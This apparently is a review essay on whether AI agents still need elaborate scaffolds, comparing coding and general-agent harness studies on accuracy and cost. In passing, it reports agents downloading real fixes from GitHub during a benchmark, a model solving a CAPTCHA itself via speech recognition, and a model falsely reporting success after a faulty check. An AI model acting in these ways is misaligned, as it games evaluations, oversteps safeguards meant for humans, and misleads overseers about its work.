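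Barbaste and colleagues cite a project that started from a coding agent with only a command line and automatically improved its scaffold. When the developers tested the components separately, the improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, while the new system prompt alone didn't help. If that holds more widely, the part of a scaffold that most resembles prompt engineering is already the least valuable, and the decline of prompt engineering is weak evidence that the other parts will decline too.

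Some of the work that prompts used to do has also moved into code, rather than into the model as the analogy would suggest. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight coding agents in April and July 2026 and found that rules for the agents' behaviour were moving from written instructions into configuration. OpenAI advises developers to stop describing the output format in the prompt and use a feature that checks the format automatically. It also tells them to leave out the current date, because GPT-5.5 already has it. No model can learn today's date in training, so some code outside the model must be supplying it.

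## Do coding agents still need elaborate scaffolds?

Programming is a good area for checking whether models have absorbed their scaffolds, because tests can score the work automatically and researchers have run the same models in many coding agents. Scaffold design clearly mattered at first. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, the forerunner of mini-swe-agent, with the first experiments showing that redesigning the tools could substantially raise a model's score without changing the model.

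As of late 2026, most experiments that hold the model fixed show little difference in accuracy between elaborate and minimal coding scaffolds. The exceptions mostly involve particular pairings of model and scaffold, and the elaborate scaffold is more accurate in some of them and less accurate in others. Differences in cost are larger and more consistent.

### Swapping the scaffold and repeating the run

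An agent that attempts the same tasks twice doesn't solve exactly the same ones each time, because models generate text partly at random. Scores from ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. If a study runs each scaffold only once, readers can't tell a small improvement from luck.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, addressed this by comparing the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between reruns of the same scaffold. They ran seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Claude Code and OpenCode have special tools for searching and editing files, long system prompts and automatic compaction. mini-swe-agent has none of these, and without compaction, an attempt ends if its history overflows the context window. They used 492 problems from SWE-bench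 Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which take a person more than an hour each, and four also attempted the rest. Liu and Han cut off internet access after finding that 71% of early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub.

The results on the larger set were close, except for OpenCode's with the two Qwen models. If a cell has two numbers, the second is from a rerun.

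| Model | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code led mini-swe-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The bounds are looser for individual models. Eight of the twelve pairwise differences are within 5 points, and one run over 445 tasks can't reliably detect a difference smaller than that.

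Swapping the scaffold also changed about as many individual outcomes as running the same scaffold again. On the hardest tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% in both cases, compared with 26% when the model changed. A scaffold with strengths of its own should do better than others on the same tasks each time. Liu and Han tested this with the two Qwen models. Among the tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in each round, the same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 and the successful scaffold changed on 7, about what chance would produce.

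They also took parts out of Claude Code while it ran Claude Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or going back to a Claude Code release from a year earlier each changed the number of tasks solved, out of the 45 hardest, by at most one. This suggests that these changes matter little, but with only 45 tasks, even a true difference of 13 percentage points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

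The best-measured exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points. When a reply from Qwen hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode didn't, which ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts and is the likely cause of the gap. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts, although chance could explain that gain (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-swe-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, in two runs each, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

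One small test bears directly on whether reasoning models now do work that scaffolds used to do. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's written reasoning, its score on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-swe-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two larger scaffolds. This would make sense if elaborate scaffolds help mainly when a model doesn't reason on its own. But the 11-point drop represents only five tasks, so the test needs repeating on a larger set.

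Most other benchmarks also show that a minimal scaffold is hard to beat. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another small open-source agent, on 642 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for a gap. For a weaker model, Inkling, the gap was 7.5 points, with OpenCode first, mini-swe-agent close behind and Pi last.

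*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on longer tasks, each a chain of requests that all change the same code. It runs four models in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), OpenHands and Pi, and compares each pairing with the same model in mini-swe-agent. None of the twelve pairings completed more chains than mini-swe-agent. Five were clearly worse, and the other seven showed no clear difference.

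### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect near zero could mean that the scaffold makes no difference, or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found signs that it helps on some and hurts on others. He compared each developer's own scaffold with deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with any company's models, on 80 private tasks with two attempts at each. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents (a difference of 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 6.9). Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well in both scaffolds overall, but its results differed between them on some kinds of task.

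| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks | Anthropic's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to company code | 61 | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Programming contests | 19 | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| All | 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |

The overall difference depends on the mix of tasks. If half the tasks had come from contests and the two effects had stayed the same, Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 7 points.

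Shuffling the task labels produced a contrast this strong only 0.3% of the time, but Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for others to test. GPT-5.5 showed nothing similar because it solved every contest task in both scaffolds. The 80 tasks also weren't a random sample, since Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which Opus and GPT-5.5 had disagreed in an earlier round, when each ran in its own developer's scaffold. The result is best taken as a warning that a small average gain doesn't guarantee a small gain for a particular user.

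### Why some comparisons find large gaps

Other studies report much larger effects. To judge them, it helps to know how large a gap luck alone would produce. Suppose k scaffolds are equally good, and a share f of tasks change outcome whenever the same agent runs twice. With n tasks and r runs per scaffold, the expected gap between the best and the worst is

gap ≈ d √(f / 2nr)

where d is about 1.7 for three scaffolds and 2.7 for seven. The gap grows with the number of scaffolds because each one is another chance for an extreme score. Liu and Han's rerun figure of 13% gives a rough value for f, though it will vary between benchmarks.

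The formula can be applied to three studies. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or recovering an interrupted process. Only some of these tasks involve programming. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven scaffolds on 350 real software problems, three times each.

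| Study | Scaffolds | Tasks × runs | Gap expected from luck | Gaps found, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 3 | 50 × 1 | 6 points | 2 and 8 points |
| *Harness-Bench*, tasks fully completed | 7 | 274 × 1 | 4 points | 4 to 16 points |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | 7 | 350 × 3 | 2 points | 10 to 24 points |

Most of the differences in pass rate that Vats and Golev found between scaffolds could be due to chance. The largest was with MiniMax, where Goose passed 38% of tasks and OpenCode passed 46%, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0 to 18 points. OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a program from scratch, compared with 38% for the other two, but there were only eight such tasks.

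The gaps in *Claw-SWE-Bench* are far too large to be luck. A possible explanation is that some scaffolds were barely connected to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, with two versions of its adapter, the code that links a scaffold to the benchmark. With the bare version, the model had to write out its changes as a patch in an exact format, and 69% of the patches couldn't be applied. It solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full version, which let the model edit files and then extracted the changes automatically, the same model in the same scaffold solved 71.2%.

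That 52-point difference doesn't measure how well OpenClaw organises work. It doesn't explain the main results either, because all seven scaffolds had the full adapter in those runs. The largest gap, 24.3 points on Qwen 3.6-flash, is between Hermes Agent at 62.8% and GenericAgent at 38.5%. GenericAgent's designers built it to save tokens, and its run cost $39 compared with $104 for Hermes, so part of this gap is a trade between accuracy and money. Even without GenericAgent and an automatically improved version of it, the five remaining scaffolds, all of them working, differ by 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points on the three models. *Doc2Harness* (2026) compares an older scaffold gap of 27.4 points with 29.4 points for the choice of model, but the 27.4 figure comes from the benchmark's first version.

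In *Harness-Bench*, the gap in average score between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, but 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B. The score gives credit for partly finished work. Two scaffolds caused almost all of the Qwen gap. The model scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, but between 58.3 and 65.1 in the other five.

Yao and colleagues found in the records that Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, although it could have read the files from the command line, as other models did. Such calls appeared in only 33 of 261 tasks, so they explain just part of the collapse. In other tasks, Qwen reached the right decisions but never wrote them to files. The same model solved 79.3% of Liu and Han's larger set in mini-swe-agent with only a command line, so it doesn't generally need a file-reading tool, and something about its pairing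 with Goose caused the failure.

The two benchmarks therefore show that a badly matched scaffold can lower scores a great deal, and that scores can differ by several points between competent scaffolds. They don't show that elaborate scaffolds beat minimal ones, because neither benchmark includes a bare command-line loop for comparison.

### Do weaker models gain more?

If models are absorbing their scaffolds, stronger models should depend less on which scaffold they run in. *Harness-Bench* supports this. Across its ten models, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). But the share of tasks fully completed varied more than average scores did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, completed between 23% and 32% of tasks depending on the scaffold.

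A comparison by Ramp, a financial software company, supports the same conclusion, with a notable exception. Ramp ran coding models in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the change in each model's performance between the two scaffolds with its score on an index of general ability. The table shows the three largest losses and the three smallest.

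| Model | Ability index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across 13 models, ability accounted for 30% of the variation in these changes, and the trend just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra is a poor fit for the trend, since it outscored Claude Opus 5.5 when each ran in its own scaffold but fell more than 10 points behind when both ran in the generic one. Muse Wonder scored almost the same as Terra on the index but lost hardly anything in the switch. A developer may also have trained a model in its own scaffold, and the loss would then reflect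 unfamiliar tools more than a lack of ability.

Naresh Jain's *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) tested the idea on a single realistic job. Agents had to build a web service that takes customers' requests, passes them to an ordering system and responds correctly to many kinds of failure. Half of the runs had an additional scaffold containing machine-readable specifications, worked examples of the failure cases, and a procedure for testing the program against them. Success depended on 178 separate tests that the agents never saw.

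The strong model, GPT-6 Sol, succeeded in 10 of 10 runs both with and without the scaffold, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent that gives Jain's figures. The scaffold multiplied Sol's token use by 10.5 and raised its cost per attempt from $0.41 to $2.68. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the scaffold and 10 of 10 with it, a difference that chance would produce about 0.3% of the time. Each successful Luna run with the scaffold cost about $0.27, a third less than a Sol run without it.

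Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about scaffolding in general. First, Sol was already at the maximum, so no scaffold could have raised its score, and ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Second, the scaffold supplied information as well as a procedure. Luna's failed runs passed about 95% of the functional tests on average, and the errors were often in details of the required format, such as a wrong error code or a misnamed setting. Written specifications could fix these without improving the way the model works, and Jain's design can't separate the effect of the specifications from that of the testing.

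According to Alfred and Bob (2026) in *The harness that decides least wins*, the December 2026 paper *Freehand* argues that a scaffold should give the model a command line, its own memory and a running count of what it has spent, and leave everything else to the model. Fixed workflows, tool sets and time limits would then help weaker models but hold back stronger ones. On this view, much of a scaffold substitutes the engineers' judgement for the model's, which gets in the way once the model's judgement is better.

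Alfred and Bob tested this on a small scale with Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. One scaffold required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and stopped any command after 20 seconds. The other let the model choose its own workflow and time limits. On seven ordinary tasks, every run passed with both scaffolds, but the freer one was 13% to 17% cheaper. The eighth task involved a program that takes 35 seconds to build, so the strict scaffold's time limit made the task very hard. One of four attempts passed with the strict scaffold, and all four passed with the freer one.

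They found no reversal, since Haiku also did better with less structure. But their test could hardly have found one, because a workflow can't help a weak model that already passes every ordinary task without it. The eighth task shows that a bad preset harms both models, which is not very surprising.

The larger studies contain better evidence against a simple reversal. In *BOBA*, GLM-5.3-Flash did clearly worse in the other three scaffolds than in mini-swe-agent, by as much as 29 points in Codex, and its changes broke existing features more often. The other three models mostly stayed within 5 points. In Liu and Han's study, the weakest model scored best in mini-swe-agent, while Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better in Claude Code. None of these scaffolds imposes a workflow as strict as the one Alfred and Bob wrote, so the studies don't test *Freehand*'s claim exactly. Still, if extra structure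 generally helped weaker models, these results should have shown some sign of it.

A better predictor may be whether the scaffold supplies something specific that the model lacks. Luna lacked the exact specification. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), models lacked space in the context window. The scaffold in that study keeps the full record of a task outside the model and shortens old results in the window only when space runs low. It produced large gains when the window was tight, nearly doubling a small model's score with a limit of 20,000 tokens. When space was ample, it made little difference on two of the three benchmarks.

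### What the scaffold does to the bill

Cost differs between scaffolds mainly because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Let P be the fixed text that a scaffold sends each time (its system prompt and tool descriptions), h the text that each step adds, and n the number of steps. Without compaction, the total input is

nP + hn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with little fixed text can still use more tokens if the model takes more steps in it. In Liu and Han's study, the fixed text (P) was 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-swe-agent. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-swe-agent. If each step had added 500 tokens in both, Claude Code would have sent about 4.4 million tokens per task and mini-swe-agent about 5.0 million. Mini-swe-agent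 also used the most tokens in the actual runs.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two scaffolds took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code was the most expensive because of the fixed text and retained reasoning. It cost 4.28 yuan per solved task, compared with 1.36 yuan for OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three scaffolds' costs per attempt were within 10% of one another.

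A study from the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar pattern. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that the study ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, using 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and repeating each task three times. According to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, none of the study's 42 comparisons found a significant difference in quality, but the most expensive scaffold cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. Thirty tasks per benchmark are too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy, though enough to detect a fivefold difference in cost.

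The largest reported difference is much less reliable. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their figures imply that Goose used roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which seems too few for an agent that resends its history. They took the totals from each scaffold's own reports and acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute. *Harness-Bench* ran the same two scaffolds with other models and tasks, and on its general tasks OpenCode always used less than four times as many tokens as Goose. Averaged over all tasks, Goose cost slightly more.

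Arjmandi's study had a related accounting problem, because his program counted cached input twice for deepagents. Cached input is text the model has recently processed, and it costs less than other input. Some developers' software includes it in the input total, and some reports it separately. The first version of the paper put the cost of a solved task in deepagents at 2.6 times that in Anthropic's scaffold and 1.8 times that in OpenAI's. The correction lowered the ratios to between 1.3 and 1.6 for Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 for OpenAI's. The amount Arjmandi paid for Claude is still uncertain, because 58 of the runs on his Anthropic account left no record of their usage.

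Extra scaffolding can also save money. *Fragments* (2026), a July column on the site that later published Jain's test, reports that attention to scaffolds reduces token use and makes weaker models useful. Jain's results support the claim about weaker models but not the one about token use, at least for Sol. The clearest saving appears in *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long proposals for changes to large software systems. Claude Opus 5 completed 14 tasks in each of Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, but in mini-swe-agent it took 3.2 times as long, generated 5 times as many tokens and cost 2.8 times as much.

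## Where does the scaffold still change what a strong model can do?

Most coding agents solve about as many tasks in a minimal scaffold as in an elaborate one. Outside coding, experiments in 2026 found gaps of 25 points or more between scaffolds, in some cases with the strongest models of the time.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games on a grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and kept only the games that people could finish.

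The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the model takes a, the level scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more than early ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two scaffolds, tested on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models, while the "Provider Adapter" uses features that the model's developer designed for it.

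| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

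At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, but a gap this large at all six settings can't plausibly be luck.

Most of the gap probably comes from games that Astra never finished in the standard scaffold, and less of it from wasted actions. ARC Prize counts 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, including the public games. There were up to 480 combinations, from 80 games at six effort levels. The adapter's scores suggest that Astra left few of them unsolved with it, so Astra must have left many unsolved in the standard scaffold. On the combinations it solved in both, Astra still used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

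### What the adapter changed

The adapter changed what information the model kept between actions. In the standard scaffold, the model receives earlier boards and its own visible replies, but not its private reasoning, which the scaffold discards after every action. The model is invited to write notes for itself in its replies, but once the history passes 175,000 characters, the scaffold drops the oldest turns, including any notes in them. The adapter keeps the private reasoning, in a form that only the developer can read, and summarises a long history instead of dropping the oldest turns.

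Neither feature contains any knowledge of the games, and ARC Prize doesn't give models code execution or other tools by default. Scaffolds that contain knowledge of the games can produce very high scores that don't carry over to other games. Researchers built one with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a scaffold built to contain as much human knowledge as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games.

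OpenAI had found the memory problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model could see its past moves but not its reasoning for them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that one standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results for both setups.

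Testing every model in the same setup helps rank them, but this setup is harsher than the eight-line loop from the first section because it drops history that the loop would keep. Much of Astra's 36-point gain therefore reflects how badly forgetting hurts a model, and clever planning in the adapter isn't needed to explain that part.

Summarising seems to matter more than keeping the model's private reasoning. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested the adapter's features separately on some of the games with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model. With summaries and the instruction to take notes, but without the old reasoning, the model reached 63 of the adapter's 72 points. The adapter also raised Astra's score by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to "none", which fits this pattern if that setting really produces no private reasoning to keep.

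Better models can make up for some of the missing memory. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote very compact notes in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a step in a plan, which probably helped because each note had to preserve more of what the scaffold discarded. But the gain from better memory was no smaller for Astra, at 36 points compared with 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures come from different sets of games.

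By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the best models at or near the maximum score, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. We can't tell from the list whether newer models still need the adapter, because it gives one score per model without naming the scaffold. GPT-6's entry of 99.95% matches its result with the adapter.

Memory can also be a file. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a basic coding agent a log of the whole game, which the agent can search by writing programs. On the public games, the agent scored within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier scaffold while using less than a quarter of the tokens. One agent wrote a program that replayed every action in the log to check whether its theory of the game predicted each board. When ARC Prize ran Astra in this scaffold, Astra built up a small library of programs for a maze game, with separate ones for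 navigation, combat and moving patrols.

### Twenty-eight points on GAIA

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace, an independent researcher and the study's only author, registered the design and predictions before collecting data.

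One scaffold is a plain ReAct loop. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh run carries it out. The planner-actor-rater scaffold uses separate calls to plan, act and judge, and can send the work back for another round. These scores cover the 86 harder questions and exclude attempts that a fault in Anthropic's interface cut short.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap in points |
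|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this was true on the 53 easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions, and Starace rejected the prediction.

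The size of the Opus gap is uncertain. The fault cut short Opus's attempts only in the two structured scaffolds, and counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The fault tended to occur after old web addresses had dropped out of the context, which happens in long runs, so the missing questions may well have been harder than average. If so, the true gap is below 28 points.

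A bigger problem is that the ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect both the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools. Opus's scores differ by 1.3 points between them, Sonnet's by 3.5 and Haiku's by 26.2. On the easier questions, Haiku's scores differ by 25 points and the other two models' by less than 3. With equal tools, then, the weakest Claude model was by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as Starace had predicted.

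The same problem affects the finding about model families. On the harder questions, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models, 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, though chance could explain the Gemini and GPT-5.5 gains. Starace concludes that a model's family matters more than its strength. But the search tool used each company's own search service where one was available, while every model's ReAct agent had the same browser. The Claude models may have gained more from switching from the browser to search.

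Starace also turned reasoning off for every model because its cost varied unpredictably, although the registered plan had it on. A scaffold that requires a plan should help more when the model isn't reasoning on its own, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, as people normally use these models. And since GAIA's answers to these questions are public, some of the scores may reflect memorization. The study is good evidence that a score from one scaffold can badly understate what a model can do, but much weaker evidence that stronger models need more structure.

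### Which pairings survive a change of task?

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of four scaffolds and five models on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench, which has 120 everyday computer tasks, ALE-CLI, which has 99 professional ones, and a set of 63 hard command-line problems they selected from Terminal-Bench 4. The scaffolds were OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek's scaffold, and an agent they assembled from the openJiuwen framework. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

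On Terminal-Bench 4, which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in Pi. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the variation between scaffolds could be luck. By the formula in the previous section, four equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 7 points between best and worst on 63 tasks by chance. Claude's gap across the four was 27 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's was only 6.

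Li and colleagues emphasise that the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models, but in many of these cases their scores differed very little. Each model had a scaffold that stayed within 4 points of the best on every benchmark.

| Model | Best on TUA-Bench, ALE-CLI and Terminal-Bench 4 | Steadiest scaffold | Points behind the best on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code, Claude Code, OpenHands | OpenHands | 3.7, 1.1, 0 |
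| GPT-6 Astra | openJiuwen, Pi, Pi | Pi | 1.0, 0, 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | openJiuwen, OpenHands, DeepSeek's | OpenHands | 0.2, 0, 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | openJiuwen, openJiuwen, openJiuwen | openJiuwen | 0, 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | openJiuwen, OpenHands, DeepSeek's | openJiuwen | 0, 0.4, 1.6 |

Choosing a model's steadiest scaffold after seeing the scores makes the pairing look somewhat better than it would on new tasks. Still, a good pairing seems to carry over between benchmarks more often than the changing winners suggest. The clearest case is Kimi, for which openJiuwen beat the next best scaffold by 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points. It stayed ahead on each benchmark even without the three tasks that favoured it most.

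Records of individual runs suggest why some pairings of model and scaffold fail. Kimi often tried to edit a file without supplying the new content. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this ended 48 of Kimi's runs. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing, which avoided the error. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the agent until the task's deadline. GPT set time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, and Pi was its best scaffold on two benchmarks.

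A scaffold can determine whether a strong model gets the chance to fix its own mistake. In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image. In both Pi and openJiuwen, it ran an image editor without including a command to quit. In Pi, the editor hung until the 40-minute deadline, so Kimi never learned of its mistake and the task failed. In openJiuwen, the scaffold stopped the editor after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then diagnosed the mistake, found that the editor had already saved the image, and finished in 11 minutes overall.

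Reminders had much less effect. openJiuwen reminds the model to check every requirement before it finishes, and Kimi received this reminder on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. The reminder did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read. On one task, Kimi spent seven more turns repeating a faulty check and again reported success.

Even a useful prompt can raise the score in a way the user might not want. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT reached a CAPTCHA and asked the user to solve it. Pi and DeepSeek's scaffold then ended the run, with no credit. openJiuwen instead sent a standard message telling GPT to continue. GPT installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task.

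### Why does coding look different?

Some of the gaps between scaffolds in coding are small because the scores are already near 100%, as with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved only about 70% of Liu and Han's problems in both mini-swe-agent and Claude Code, so the choice of scaffold made little difference even with plenty of room to improve. On GAIA, Haiku had more room to improve than Opus because it scored lower with ReAct, but its best scaffold raised its score by less.

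A full context window is a better explanation for ARC-AGI-3, where summarising the history recovered most of the adapter's score. It can't be the whole explanation, because mini-swe-agent doesn't summarise either and still performs about as well as Claude Code. Coding tasks may overflow the window less often. They also leave the agent's work in files, so an agent that forgets what it wrote can read it again, whereas an agent playing a game can't go back to earlier boards. The subtitle of *When the harness decides success* refers to this difference with the phrase "state that cannot be re-observed".

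This makes the command line valuable as memory, but having one doesn't guarantee a good result. OpenClaw had both memory and code tools, yet it scored only 5.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in May 2026. Every scaffold in Li and colleagues' study also had a command line, and some pairings of model and scaffold still did badly. Overflow can't explain those failures well, since openJiuwen had to compress Kimi's history on only one of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. Time limits and stopping rules explain more of them, just as a missing prompt to continue probably explained Qwen's trouble with OpenCode. These failures are more like the exceptions in coding than the memory problem in ARC-AGI-3.

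Training is the hardest explanation to test with these results. Developers train models on coding loops, which may be why a bare command line suits them so well. OpenAI says it trains its models with earlier reasoning kept and long conversations summarised, so the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold both dropped earlier reasoning and differed from the training setup. Switching to the adapter removed both problems at once. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best for its model, though. In Li and colleagues' study, Codex never gave GPT its highest score, while Claude Code gave Claude its highest on two of three benchmarks. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of memory, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, each in a different scaffold, and then test each copy in the other's scaffold.

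## Can a model be trained to do without its scaffold?

Developers can try to remove a scaffold without losing its benefits by training a model on what it did inside the scaffold. The model and scaffold together act as the teacher. Developers train a student, often a copy of the same model, to reproduce the teacher's work, then test it without the scaffold. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another system.

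One way to measure success is the share of the scaffold gain that the student recovers:

R = [A(m′, s₀) − A(m, s₀)] / [A(m, s) − A(m, s₀)]

Here m is the original model, m′ is the trained student, s is the scaffold, and s₀ is a minimal scaffold, or no scaffold if the task is to answer a single question. R is 0 if training recovers nothing and 1 if the student matches the teacher. A value above 1 means the student also learned something the scaffold didn't provide, so a high R doesn't prove that a model has absorbed its scaffold.

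### Removing the written steps

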